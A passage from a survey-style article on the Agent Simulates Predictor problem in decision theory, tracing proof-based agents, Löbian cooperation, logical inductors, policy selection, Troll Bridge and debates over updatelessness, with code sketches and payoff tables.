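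3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev called step 1 "playing chicken with the universe." The 2010 agent would also have taken any action it had proved it would not take, but only as a side effect of picking the largest payoff, whereas step 1 makes this an explicit rule. Proving two different payoffs for the same action would amount to proving that the agent does not take it, so if PA is sound, each action has at most one provable payoff. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent therefore finds only the two genuine theorems and one-boxes.

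Against an ASP predictor that can prove PA sound, this agent gets $1,000, like the one in LaVictoire's failing case. PA can trace the predictor's run and prove that the box is empty, so that one-boxing pays nothing. It cannot also prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, because the two theorems would together trigger step 1. Step 1 therefore blocks the theorem the agent would need in order to one-box, along with the spurious payoffs it is meant to block.

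The oracle agent solves the problem with a time limit, provided that the predictor can simulate its oracle calls too. Each call takes one step, so the agent's run is short. If N is larger than the number of steps in that run, PA can prove that the forecast will match the action. It cannot prove what the forecast is, because that would amount to proving what the agent does. In ASP, the forecast comes from a separate finite search, whose result PA can prove. A commenter on the December post said they had a good enough account of problems where easy proofs connect actions to payoffs, but no good account of even slightly "unfair" ones like ASP.

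In 2012, Slepnev designed an agent that needs neither an oracle nor a fixed proof bound. It searches until it has proved at least one payoff for each action. Let L be the length of the longest of those proofs. The agent then examines all proofs shorter than 10^L, and if one of them shows that it will not take some action, it takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the best payoff it has found.

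Slepnev tested the design on a program that returns 5 if A() returns 1, and 10 otherwise. Suppose the agent first found a spurious proof that action 2 yields 0. The genuine proof that action 2 yields 10 is short, so together they give a proof, well under 10^L in length, that the agent does not take action 2. The agent would find this proof and take action 2, so a sound system cannot contain the spurious proof. This protection can fail if a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the genuine one, because the genuine proof may then be longer than 10^L.

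A reader asked whether this design ruled out any solution to ASP in which the predictor finds a short proof that the agent one-boxes. If the agent can find the same proof, it concludes that it will not two-box, and the design then makes it two-box. Slepnev answered that the predictor in the 2011 model has stronger axioms, so a statement with a short proof in the predictor's system might have only a very long one in the agent's. The reader pointed out that the agent would still have to prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, which seemed to require a proof that its own system is consistent. Slepnev replied that the 2011 argument already showed that this kind of agent fails, and wondered whether an agent that looked for proofs of some other form might succeed.

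### Keeping the forecast out of reach

*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir Nesov, 2012) generalized the rule about playing chicken. In Nesov's "diagonal step", an agent checks whether some method of prediction reaches a conclusion about what it will do and, if so, does the opposite. The agent can apply this step to its own reasoning to avoid learning its decision too early.

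Nesov wanted to keep such an agent predictable in another way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players can cooperate if each can prove "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates" and "if I defect, the other player defects". Neither has to prove "I cooperate" first. The diagonal step blocks only a proof of that unconditional statement, so the conditional ones may still be provable.

In ASP, the agent can also work out the forecast without assuming anything about its own action, so the forecast is the same for both of its options. Nesov therefore applied the diagonal step to the forecast. The predictor forecasts one-boxing if it can prove that the agent one-boxes, and two-boxing otherwise. The agent searches for proofs for K steps and two-boxes if it proves that the predictor forecasts one-boxing.

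The agent never has to carry out this threat if both proof systems are sound. If it proved within K steps that the forecast was one-boxing, the forecast would rest on a proof that the agent one-boxes, but the agent would then two-box, making that proof's conclusion false. So after K steps, the agent has no proof that the box is full. It can then one-box if it has proved that one-boxing would lead to a forecast of one-boxing. Nesov hoped that such an agent might be simple enough for the weak predictor to predict.

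Slepnev asked whether the predictor would simply foresee two-boxing. Dai did not understand the proposal either, because if the predictor forecasts one-boxing, a trace of its run proves this, and an agent that searches all proofs up to a certain length will find the trace. Nesov replied that K is very small compared with what the agent could do. The agent could simulate the predictor, but it decides as soon as it has proved the conditional theorem, before its search reaches the trace.

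This works only if the conditional theorem is found within K steps and the trace is not. Nesov did not prove that the theorem has a proof that short, and listed a formal proof that both programs one-box as an open problem. LaVictoire's failing case has the same gap. To prove "if I one-box, the box is full", the agent has to show that its one-boxing would have a proof short enough for the predictor to find. A one-line program that one-boxes has such a proof, but many programs one-box for reasons that take far longer to prove.

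Choosing K can be difficult even in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. If the genuine proofs about payoffs have length L, the agent has to guard against proofs of length a little more than 2L, which is the length of a refutation that combines a genuine proof with a spurious one. The commenter endoself noted that K is part of the agent's code, so raising K might lengthen the proofs about the agent and so increase L. Nesov agreed that this could happen. In that case, K has to be chosen using an upper bound on L that still holds once K is in the code.

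Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world are opponents whose choices it should avoid predicting. Nesov answered that the post collected uses of a trick and did not propose a complete algorithm. Nesov suggested that perhaps an agent should avoid predicting any fact outright if it can still predict that fact given an assumption about its own action. That might even be a good definition of control: an agent controls an event if it can't predict the event outright but can predict it for each action it might take.

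### Searching for one kind of proof

Nesov's predictor fills the box only if it proves that the agent one-boxes. It resembles FairBot, a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Two FairBots can cooperate through Löb's theorem, which suggests that the same kind of reasoning might lead the agent to one-box and the predictor to fill the box.

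In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) considers a FairBot that examines proofs of up to k symbols. If k is large enough, two copies of this FairBot cooperate with each other. This is not obvious, because each copy is waiting for a proof that the other will cooperate, and one might expect both to search up to their limits, find nothing and defect. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and all of them got it wrong at first, as Critch had too.

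*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* credits Slepnev with a short argument for the version without a limit on proof length. Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent does, so PA can prove □P → P from FairBot's source code. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. Both copies find the proof and cooperate.

The argument doesn't require identical programs. Let P now be "program 1 cooperates with program 2" and Q be "program 2 cooperates with program 1".

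1. Each program cooperates on finding a proof that the other does, so PA proves □P → Q and □Q → P.
2. A proof of "P and Q" yields a proof of P and a proof of Q. So PA proves □(P and Q) → (P and Q).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "P and Q".

Two such programs can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. If both programs cooperated by default and defected only if they found a proof that the other defects, the same three steps would show that both defect.

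Critch extended the result to programs with limited searches. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k symbols". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If a system proves

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k,

then there is some number beyond which the system proves p(k) for every k. For FairBot, p(k) is "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy", and f(k) can be k itself. Critch also showed that two different programs of this kind cooperate when their limits are unequal, as long as both limits are large enough and each program allows for the length of the other's code. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, reports that Duclaux and colleagues have now checked Löbian cooperation by machine.

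To apply the argument to ASP, let O be "the agent one-boxes" and F be "the predictor fills the box". The predictor's rule gives □O → F. The argument also needs □F → O, meaning that the agent one-boxes if it proves that the box is full. Slepnev's UDT agent takes both boxes if it finds such a proof, so Slepnev expected it to two-box even against this predictor. Slepnev added that the agent too would have to search for only one kind of proof to get cooperation like FairBot's.

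Such an agent is easy to write:

```
def A():
    for proof in agent_proofs:
        if proof shows "predictor()=1":
            return 1
    return 2
```

Now □F → O holds as well, and the Löbian argument shows that the predictor fills the box and the agent one-boxes. By Critch's result, this can happen even if the agent's limit is far larger than the predictor's. The agent may well trace the predictor's whole run and learn that the box is full, but it still leaves the $1,000 and gets $1,000,000.

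This agent wins ASP, but it no longer compares payoffs. If it faces Nesov's rock, which is marked "one-boxing" and stands beside a full box, it proves that the box is full and gives up $1,000 for no gain. If the transparent box held $2,000,000, the agent would still take only the $1,000,000. The designer has already decided that one-boxing is the right response to a full box, whereas Slepnev's agent was supposed to work that out from the text of U().

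FairBot has a similar flaw, because it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would give it a higher payoff. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* introduces PrudentBot, which cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent" proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates. The paper also shows that, within its class of programs, any program that chooses its action based only on how the opponent acts toward it, and that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot, also cooperates with the program that always cooperates.

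An ASP agent could make a similar check by asking what the predictor would do with a program that always two-boxes. It would then two-box when the predictor is the rock, since the rock predicts one-boxing for everyone. But the agent would have to know which part of the world is the predictor and be able to run it on other programs. In Slepnev's setting, the agent gets only the world's source code, which may not separate neatly into an agent and a predictor.

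### Committing before the simulation is finished

In 2016, Alex Mennen proposed an algorithm that can commit to one-boxing before it finishes simulating the predictor. The agent has to know by then that at least one of its options pays something. Drescher replied with two harder variants of ASP, in which the agent can't know this without the simulation.

In one variant, the agent has to output a complete simulation of the predictor, followed by "one box" or "two boxes". Each option is therefore a whole string, and the agent has to prove that its simulation is correct before it can prove that the string pays anything. Drescher asked when the algorithm would get a chance to commit to one-boxing. By the time it has found an output worth choosing, it has already learned the predictor's forecast.

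Mennen answered that the algorithm would need a change, but wasn't alarmed, because the algorithm was meant to be a minimal solution, not a fully general one. The agent could look for ways to divide its output into pieces and choose each piece separately. It would settle on "one box" early enough for the predictor to follow, and fill in the simulation later. It would need a heuristic for deciding which divisions to consider and how much computing power to give each.

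Choosing in pieces creates a further problem. "One box" pays only if the agent then outputs a correct simulation, so the agent has to prove that it will do this before it can see the value of one-boxing. Löb's theorem shows that proof systems have trouble proving that their own later conclusions will be correct. Mennen suggested handing the simulation to a simple subroutine. The agent could then prove that the subroutine copies the predictor's run correctly without proving anything general about its own reasoning.

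In Drescher's other variant, the agent receives an encoded description of the game and needs the record of the predictor's run to decode it. Until the agent has simulated the predictor, it doesn't know that there are two boxes. Dividing up its output doesn't help, because it doesn't know what the pieces are for. By the time it has read the rules, it also knows the forecast. Drescher asked what principle would tell a UDT agent to disregard some of the conclusions it has already drawn, and Mennen had no good answer. To one-box here, an agent would have to decide how it will use a forecast before it learns either the forecast or the game.

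## Does choosing a policy early solve the problem?

UDT 1.1 chooses a policy, but it does so too late to win ASP because it computes the forecast while it is still comparing its options. An agent that chooses earlier is still unsure of many mathematical facts, so it needs a way to compare options when it has no proofs about them.

### Logical inductors

A logical inductor works like a market in mathematical statements. Each statement has a contract that pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price at stage n serves as the statement's probability. Programs called traders buy and sell the contracts, while another program supplies theorems as it proves them. The inductor sets the prices so that no trader working within a certain time limit can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If the prices kept repeating a mistake that such a trader could detect, the trader could make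 unlimited profits by betting against it, so these mistakes disappear in the long run.

Pₙ denotes the inductor's prices at stage n, and Eₙ denotes the expected values they imply. The simplest agent built on an inductor faces a long sequence of problems. On problem n, it runs the inductor to stage n, computes Eₙ[U(n) given A(n)=a] for each action a, and takes the action with the highest value. It tries to maximize only the payoff of problem n, but the inductor learns from the results of earlier problems.

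Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) shows that this agent can fail even when it chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The agent relies on the market's prices, so it takes the $5. The market then cancels the bets, since they applied only if the agent took the $10, and the trader can do the same thing next time. The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent picks its action pseudorandomly on a small fraction of problems, in a way no trader can foresee. The agent then sometimes takes the $10, and the trader loses its money.

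In ASP, exploration leads the agent to two-box. Suppose it explores on 1% of problems, taking each option half the time. The predictor runs the inductor to a much earlier stage than the agent does, so it can learn how often the agent one-boxes but not when it will explore. If the agent usually one-boxes, the predictor gives one-boxing a probability of 99.5% and fills the box every time. Whenever the agent explores by two-boxing, it gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, so the market learns that two-boxing pays more and the agent switches to it. The predictor learns this too and starts leaving the box empty. Two-boxing now pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing, so the agent never switches back. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) gives this explanation.

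The agent's conclusions from exploring were true only of choices that the predictor could not foresee. Garrabrant describes a similar failure against a predictor with exactly the same beliefs as the agent, so the agent can lose this way even when it has no more computing power than the predictor.

### Choosing a program to become

Dai had proposed a theory of early choice in January 2011, in a mailing-list post later reprinted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. It was probably the tentative theory that Slepnev mentioned that May. Dai's example was the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player has enough computing power to simulate the other, and both end up defecting. Dai thought that the weaker player should instead turn itself into a program K, which does the following:

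Simulate both original players, and cooperate if and only if both of them turn themselves into K within a certain time.

The stronger player may still simulate the weaker one and discover that the weaker one has become K. But the stronger player can then prove that the weaker one will defect unless the stronger player also becomes K, so it does, and both cooperate.

UDT 1.1 compares maps from inputs to outputs, while Dai's new theory, UDT2, compares the programs that the agent could turn itself into and the times at which it could do so. Dai suggested interrupting the "mathematical intuition" at regular intervals and querying it, for every possible program T, about what would follow if the agent now became T. At each interruption, the agent also has the option of thinking for another interval and then repeating the query.

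Dai believed that UDT2 solved ASP and two Newcomb variants that Dai had invented in April 2010, but did not give the details. One variant is the game with a time limit that Slepnev took up in 2012. In Dai's version, the predictor's simulation has 10¹⁰⁰ steps and the real agent has 10²⁰⁰. The other variant has a million boxes, and the predictor puts $1 million in every box except the one it expects the agent to choose. The predictor has 10¹⁰⁰ steps and can use any shortcuts it finds, while the agent has 10⁵⁰ more steps than the predictor. An agent that always decided as soon as possible would do well in the first variant but might be easy to predict in the second. UDT2 can in principle treat the two variants differently because it also compares times.

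Dai never made UDT2 precise and was not very happy with it by the time of the reprint. The theory also requires the agent to judge early on, using its mathematical intuition, whether more thinking would be worthwhile.

### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory, which dates from late 2016, uses a logical inductor but needs no exploration. It represents a decision problem as an "embedder", a version of the problem with a blank where the agent goes. The agent has a list of possible embedders and a list of simple strategies, and it works in three steps:

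1. It puts itself in the blank of each embedder and keeps only those embedders whose expected payoff matches that of the real problem.
2. For each remaining embedder, it finds the strategy that would earn the most in the blank.
3. It picks the embedder with the highest of these payoffs and follows the corresponding strategy.

In ASP, the agent puts "always one-box" and "always two-box" in the blank. The predictor can predict what each program will do, so the embedder assigns them $1,000,000 and $1,000 respectively, and the agent learns to one-box.

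Step 3 is optimistic, which works only if the list of embedders is finite. Suppose a button gives the agent an electric shock every time it is pressed. An infinite list could include, for every number k, an embedder in which the button gives k shocks and then dispenses rewards forever. However many shocks the agent has had, some embedder fits its experience and has rewards starting on the next press, so the agent keeps pressing. The theory also treats each choice separately, and an agent that follows it doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging.

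*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* (2017) raised another objection, based on the game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In one embedder for this game, the opponent responds to whatever program is in the blank. A program that never swerves does very well because the opponent learns to swerve. If both drivers use this embedder, they crash. The post considered whether the theory wins ASP and loses at chicken for the same reason, which is that it assumes it will earn what another program would earn if it copies that program's behaviour. It eventually attributed the failure to the test in step 1 instead.

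The 2018 write-up withdrew this objection, arguing that repeated crashes would show that the embedder was unrealistic, so the agent would drop it. One of the theory's inventors disagreed. Step 1 tests an embedder only with the agent itself in the blank, and this embedder passes because it correctly predicts a crash in that case. It still assigns a high payoff to the program that never swerves. The original paper had a continuity condition, requiring the payoffs of programs to converge if their behavior does. That condition would exclude this embedder, so whether the agent crashes depends on which embedders its designer allows.

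The theory's inventor did accept that the original proof of its optimality contained an error. The error shows up in a game where you get $1 for making the same move as an opponent who chooses between two moves with the same probabilities as you. Always making the first move earns $1, and so does always making the second, so the theory rates them equally, and its original version would choose each with 50% probability. But the two players randomize independently, so they would match only half the time, and you would earn 50 cents on average.

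### Choosing at stage f(n)

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, returned to the idea of committing early and gave it an exact form. The agent runs its inductor to an early stage f(n), far below n, and uses those beliefs to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor to stage n and hands the later beliefs to the policy, which picks the action. Demski suggests log n as one possible f(n). In slightly simplified notation, the algorithm is:

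```
m       = f(n)
best    = the policy p with the highest
          E_m[ U(x) given f(x)=m and policy(x)=p ]
policy  = a random policy if exploring on problem n, otherwise best
A(n)    = policy(P_n)
```

A policy here is a program that maps the prices Pₙ to an action. One policy chooses the action that is best according to Pₙ, which makes the agent behave like the simple one above. Another policy one-boxes regardless of the prices.

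The formula uses x instead of n because n may be too large for the inductor to have sensible beliefs about it at stage m. If f(n) is log₂ n rounded down, every number from 65,536 to 131,071 has f(x)=16. At stage 16, the agent estimates which policy would do best on a problem somewhere in that range. The policy can use the exact value of n later. The list of policies grows with n so that it eventually includes good ones. It has to grow slowly, because otherwise the agent would tend to pick policies whose value the market had overestimated.

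Choosing a policy early also changes how exploration works. The agent explores by picking a random policy at stage m, and a predictor that runs well past stage m can work out which policy it picked. If the agent explores by always two-boxing, the predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. The agent gets $1,000, and the market learns what two-boxing pays when the predictor can foresee it.

### ASP with numbers

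Demski points out that computing power and strength of axioms become a single quantity with logical inductors, because an inductor that runs for long enough comes to assign high probability to the theorems of stronger proof systems. The predictor is then an inductor that stops earlier than the agent.

Let n be 65,536. The agent can run its inductor to stage 65,536 but chooses its policy at stage 16, and the predictor stops at stage 256. The agent can easily know the forecast by stage 65,536, but not at stage 16. The predictor has to work out what happens at stage 16 to foresee the agent's policy, and if it runs the same inductor, it passes that stage on its way to 256.

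Demski considers two rules for filling the box. Under one, the predictor fills it if it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. Under the other, it puts in an amount proportional to that probability, up to $1,000,000. If the predictor correctly estimates how often each policy one-boxes, the expected payoffs are:

| Policy | Box filled at 95% or more | Box filled in proportion |
|---|---|---|
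| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box 96% of the time | $1,000,040 | $960,040 |
| One-box 94% of the time | $60 | $940,060 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With the cutoff, it pays to one-box slightly more than 95% of the time. An agent that does so 96% of the time always finds the box full and gets an extra $1,000 in the other 4% of cases, which adds $40 on average. For this it needs a source of randomness that the predictor cannot foresee, such as the later prices of statements designed to be unpredictable. With the proportional rule, a policy that one-boxes with probability p earns

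$1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p) = $1,000 + $999,000 × p,

so it is best to one-box every time.

The policy of taking whatever action looks best at stage 65,536 always two-boxes, so it appears in the last row. At stage 16, the agent can recognise that this policy earns $1,000. Nesov's agent needed a short proof that one-boxing would lead the predictor to forecast one-boxing, whereas Demski's agent only needs to expect this, which it can learn to do from earlier problems.

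These numbers are only an illustration. Demski's results are about what happens as n grows without limit, and a real inductor at stage 16 would have learned almost nothing about predictors or boxes.

The same method works in some related problems. In a counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi as its coin, the agent pays as long as it cannot compute the digit by stage f(n). In another of Demski's examples, a creator runs an agent only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it chooses its policy before it knows whether the creator ran it, it chooses to plant them. But if it already knows from its axioms or sensory data that it exists, it has nothing to gain by planting them.

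### Drescher's harder variants

Policy selection can handle the variant in which the agent must output a full simulation of the predictor along with its choice. At stage 16, the agent picks a policy of writing out the simulation when it has enough computing power, and then adding "one box". To pick this policy, the agent only has to expect such policies to earn more than the alternatives, and exploration on earlier problems can give it evidence of this. It doesn't have to prove in advance that the simulation will be correct.

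In the other variant, the agent can decode the rules of the game only after it has simulated the predictor. If the agent has already played many encoded games of this kind, the inductor may have learned by stage 16 that decoding the game and then one-boxing does well. If the game is new, the inductor's early beliefs contain nothing about boxes, and the agent would have to pick a more general policy. It could decode the rules and then do what it would have chosen if it had known the rules but not the forecast, but that policy comes close to restating Drescher's original question.

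No choice of f helps with a new game of this kind, because the agent must choose its policy either before it knows the rules or after it knows the forecast. Ordinary ASP is easier because the agent can learn the rules long before it can compute the forecast.

### How early is early enough?

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing f. The agent should choose its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns the fact that it should not act on. In the example, stage 16 is early enough for a predictor that stops at stage 256. If the predictor stopped at stage 10, the agent might already know the forecast at stage 16 and would again two-box. A designer could switch to log₂(log₂ n), which is 4 when n is 65,536, but the agent would have to rely on its beliefs from stage 4. A slower-growing f works against weaker predictors, but the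 agent takes longer to reach reasonable policies. Even with f(n) = log₂ n, it cannot use its beliefs from stage 32 until n is about 4.3 billion.

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski adds that logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the quality of early beliefs. UDT2 has the same weakness, even though its agent can keep thinking. To use that ability well, the agent would have to recognize early on how poor its beliefs are, so that it didn't commit to a bad program at once. Ideally, its early beliefs would cover everything it might later work out, so that a policy based on them would respond sensibly to each result. Demski knew of no way to achieve this.

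The agent also cannot change its policy once it has chosen one, as *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* concedes. A clever policy might use the later beliefs to work out what a better policy would do and copy it, but nothing ensures that the agent picks such a policy. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without wanting to overturn its earlier choices.

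Still, the approach helps clarify the disagreement between Drescher and Nesov over whether the forecast depends on the agent's choice. According to Demski, a decision problem can be viewed in a series of ways, one for each amount of processing power. At stage 16, the agent expects the forecast to vary with its policy, as Drescher's view requires. At stage 65,536, the forecast is a known number, and the agent can treat the predictor like Nesov's rock. Demski doubts that any single view is the correct one, although some are closer to our ordinary idea of what would have happened if we had acted differently.

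Readers suggested ways to avoid the choice of f. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for ASPs and muggings at the beginning and decide then how to handle each. Demski answered that the inductor's initial beliefs are too poor for it to recognise such problems. Several years later, Richard Ngo proposed adding a level, so that the agent uses its beliefs at stage f(f(n)) to decide how to use its beliefs at stage f(n) to choose the policy. With the numbers above, the agent would use its beliefs at stage 4 to decide how to use those at stage 16, which it would then use to decide how to use those at stage 65,536.

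Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, replied that extra levels give more protection against harmful knowledge but leave more of the decision to an early stage, when the agent knows very little. How fast f should grow remains an open choice. Soto argued that no fully general solution is possible, because the "chaos" of early beliefs is a lack of information, and the harmful knowledge is also information. To know exactly which facts to learn first, an agent must either have already thought about all of them or have happened to start with the right beliefs.

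Demski replied to Ngo that it would be better to follow human intuitions about which facts an agent should disregard. An agent may give up control to beings that we don't think exist if it disregards too much, and may miss chances to cooperate if it disregards too little.

### Troll Bridge

A better choice of f would not help with Troll Bridge, a problem whose main results Demski credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the version for policy selection, the bad reason is exploration:

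- If the agent stays where it is, it gets 5.
- If it crosses while exploring, it gets 0.
- If it crosses otherwise, it gets 10.

The agent would do best to cross whenever it isn't exploring. If it starts out expecting a low payoff from crossing, it may never learn this, because it then crosses only when exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge each time. But Demski argues that even an agent that starts out crossing will eventually stop. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0".

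1. Suppose the inductor has a proof of C by stage f(n).
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Its chosen policy would not have made it cross, because the agent knew when it chose that crossing pays 0 and staying pays 5. This assumes that n is large enough for the early beliefs to take account of such proofs.
3. So the agent must be exploring. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0.
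4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if the inductor has a proof of C by stage f(n), then C is true.
5. The agent's proof system can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves C.
6. Once this proof turns up, the agent stops crossing except when it explores.

As with the five-dollar bill, the proof is valid only because the agent acts on it. Demski expects a slower f only to delay the result, because the agent would still find the proof eventually as long as f keeps growing.

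Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it. Christiano urged great care with Löb's theorem and the phrase "sufficiently large", and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money wanted the agent to cross. Demski answered that if the inductor raises a statement's price to $1 as soon as it has a proof, this trader loses its money when the proof of C appears. The argument might fail for an inductor that comes to believe proved statements quickly but not immediately. Step 5 also calls for caution because it applies Löb's theorem to proofs found by a certain stage. Critch's version of the theorem for limited searches requires the limit to grow fast enough, whereas Demski's conclusion is supposed to hold for any f that keeps growing.

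Demski's fuller account, *Troll Bridge* (2019), begins with an agent that searches for proofs. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent gets a utility of 10 for crossing safely, −10 if the bridge explodes, and 0 for staying. By similar reasoning, it proves that crossing yields −10, so it stays. Staying is reasonable, since the agent cannot prove that PA is consistent. Demski objects only to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode.

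Refusing to cross looks wrong when the agent uses probabilities. Demski's probabilistic agent crosses automatically if it ever gives crossing a probability of 0, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for that reason. The agent again proves that the bridge would explode if it crossed, so it refuses to cross even if it would lose only 0.000001 utility from an explosion and gain 10 from a safe crossing. Demski also reports, without giving the proof, that a simple exploring agent with a logical inductor can cross safely many times, then discover the argument and never deliberately cross again.

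One reader thought this reasoning was reasonable. The reader argued that if the proof-searching agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that PA is consistent. PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, in which case the bridge explodes. Demski replied that one should work out the consequences of an action before concluding that only a mad agent would take it. A chess player who didn't do this might reject a good move just because making it would be a sign of madness. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski still considered Troll Bridge a real concern but thought there might be ways around it.

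Troll Bridge does not show that policy selection fails in ASP. The troll treats an exploratory crossing differently from a deliberate one, but the ASP predictor responds to a policy in the same way whether or not the agent picked it by exploring. Exploration in ASP therefore gives accurate evidence about each policy's payoff.

### Can an agent learn everything and then ignore some of it?

Soto argued against a general solution in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). Letting its actions depend on what it learns helps an agent respond to its circumstances, but others may exploit that dependence, as when the ASP agent's choice depends on the forecast it has computed. According to Soto, an agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use, because the same problem applies to that decision. If the decision depends on everything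 the agent has learned, others can exploit it in the same way, and if it doesn't, the agent has made it in ignorance.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to avoid information. It can learn anything, as long as it responds as its earlier self would have wanted. In ASP, the agent could read the forecast and still one-box. Soto agreed, and explained that the problem was to decide which actions should depend on which information. No single rule works for every agent, because the answer depends on the agent's starting beliefs. Agents with different starting beliefs may make incompatible commitments, which matters most when several agents race to commit first.

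Another commenter proposed that an agent should update on its calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would pay in an ordinary counterfactual mugging, but not in one that uses a digit of pi. In ASP, it would update on the forecast and two-box, as UDT 1.1 does. The commenter accepted that this rule loses some value and suggested that an agent could make up for it with explicit commitments where necessary. Soto doubted that calculations and observations can be cleanly separated, and pointed out that an agent may have to make such commitments before it has thought enough to make good ones.

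*Doubts about Updatelessness* offers a partial guide to what an agent should learn before it commits. In one example, the agent can look at a random bit, and a coin then comes up the same as the bit 75% of the time. If the coin shows 0, someone asks the agent for $1. If it shows 1, the agent gets $2, provided that it would have paid on 0. An agent that commits to paying without looking at the bit earns an average of

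0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

Suppose the agent looks at the bit first and agrees to pay only if it is 1. Half the time the bit is 0 and the agent earns nothing. The other half, it expects 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25, so it earns $0.625 on average. Looking first is therefore better, but only if the other party keeps the bit the same when working out what the agent would have done. If the other party imagines the bit changing along with the coin, the agent should commit before it looks.

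More generally, an agent should learn whatever the predictor will hold fixed, choose its policy, and only then learn the rest. In ASP, the rules and payoffs are the same for every policy but the forecast depends on the policy, so the agent should know the rules and payoffs, but not the forecast, when it chooses. This is more specific than Demski's advice to choose f carefully, but f separates facts only by how long they take to compute. That would not work in Drescher's encoded game, where the agent would have to learn the rules before the forecast even though the rules take longer to work out.

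### Revising the prior

Demski has also defended a compromise called open-minded updatelessness. An agent may revise its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had overlooked, but it doesn't update on ordinary evidence about possibilities it had already considered. This responds to the worry in *Embedded Agency* that an agent's earlier self cannot foresee every situation.

*In defense of open-minded UDT* begins with a counterfactual mugging that repeats every week with the same coin flip. A standard updateless agent keeps paying however often it has lost, because heads and tails remain equally likely in its prior. In the comments, Demski considered using a digit of pi as the coin, found it unclear whether the agent should be able to discover the digit's true value, and suggested that ASP and the transparent version of Newcomb's problem might be better test cases. ASP is simpler in one respect,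 because its predictor only has to reason about the agent that actually exists and never has to imagine mathematics being different.

Open-minded updatelessness might help with Drescher's encoded game. After decoding the rules, the agent could add the game to its prior as a possibility it had overlooked, then choose a policy without updating on the forecast. But the same calculation produces both the rules and the forecast, so the agent would need a way to tell which counts as a new possibility and which as evidence.

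Bad priors remain a problem. One participant in the *In defense of open-minded UDT* discussion worried that UDT with a broad prior would obey the arbitrary commands of imaginary gods. Another asked why this was a special problem for UDT, since an ordinary Bayesian would also never eat an apple if they strongly believed that a god would reward them for this after death. According to Soto, the basic trade-off remains under open-minded updatelessness, which is only an attempt to find partial commitments that seem safe. A defender replied that the theory can itself recommend dropping such a commitment if the agent knows of a specific reason why keeping it would be harmful, and that it would be arbitrary to assume such a reason exists if the agent knows of none.

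By 2023, Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai suggested presenting UDT to philosophers as a source of new open problems rather than a clear advance.

Cole Wyeth's *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) objects that an agent acting on its earliest beliefs about mathematics could follow a bad strategy forever because of one mathematical mistake. Wyeth also found no agreement among supporters of updateless decision theory about how early those beliefs should be. On the strongest view, an agent should keep the commitments it would have made before it existed, when it knew nothing about the universe. Policy selection is less vulnerable to bad priors, because f(n) keeps growing and the agent chooses a new policy for each problem. A mistake at stage 16 affects every problem from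 65,536 to 131,071, but the agent can correct it later.

Wyeth's alternative, "Son of EDT", is an agent that starts with evidential decision theory and uses everything it currently knows to decide which commitments to make. Wyeth expects it to succeed in problems like Newcomb's as long as it sees them coming. In ASP, it could commit to one-boxing before it simulated the predictor, and it would get the million if the predictor could foresee the commitment. Wyeth admits that the scheme is "ramshackle". A new agent that is free to modify itself might make harmful commitments before it knows anything, unless its designer finds a prior that makes it cautious at first. An agent that hears of ASP only after it has computed the predictor's forecast would still two-box, unless an earlier, more general commitment covers the case.

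## What happens when the predictor is another player?

The predictor in ASP has no payoff, because it only follows a rule, but in the bargaining problems that Dai compared with ASP, the weaker party has a payoff and can choose its move to exploit the stronger party's foresight.

### The number game

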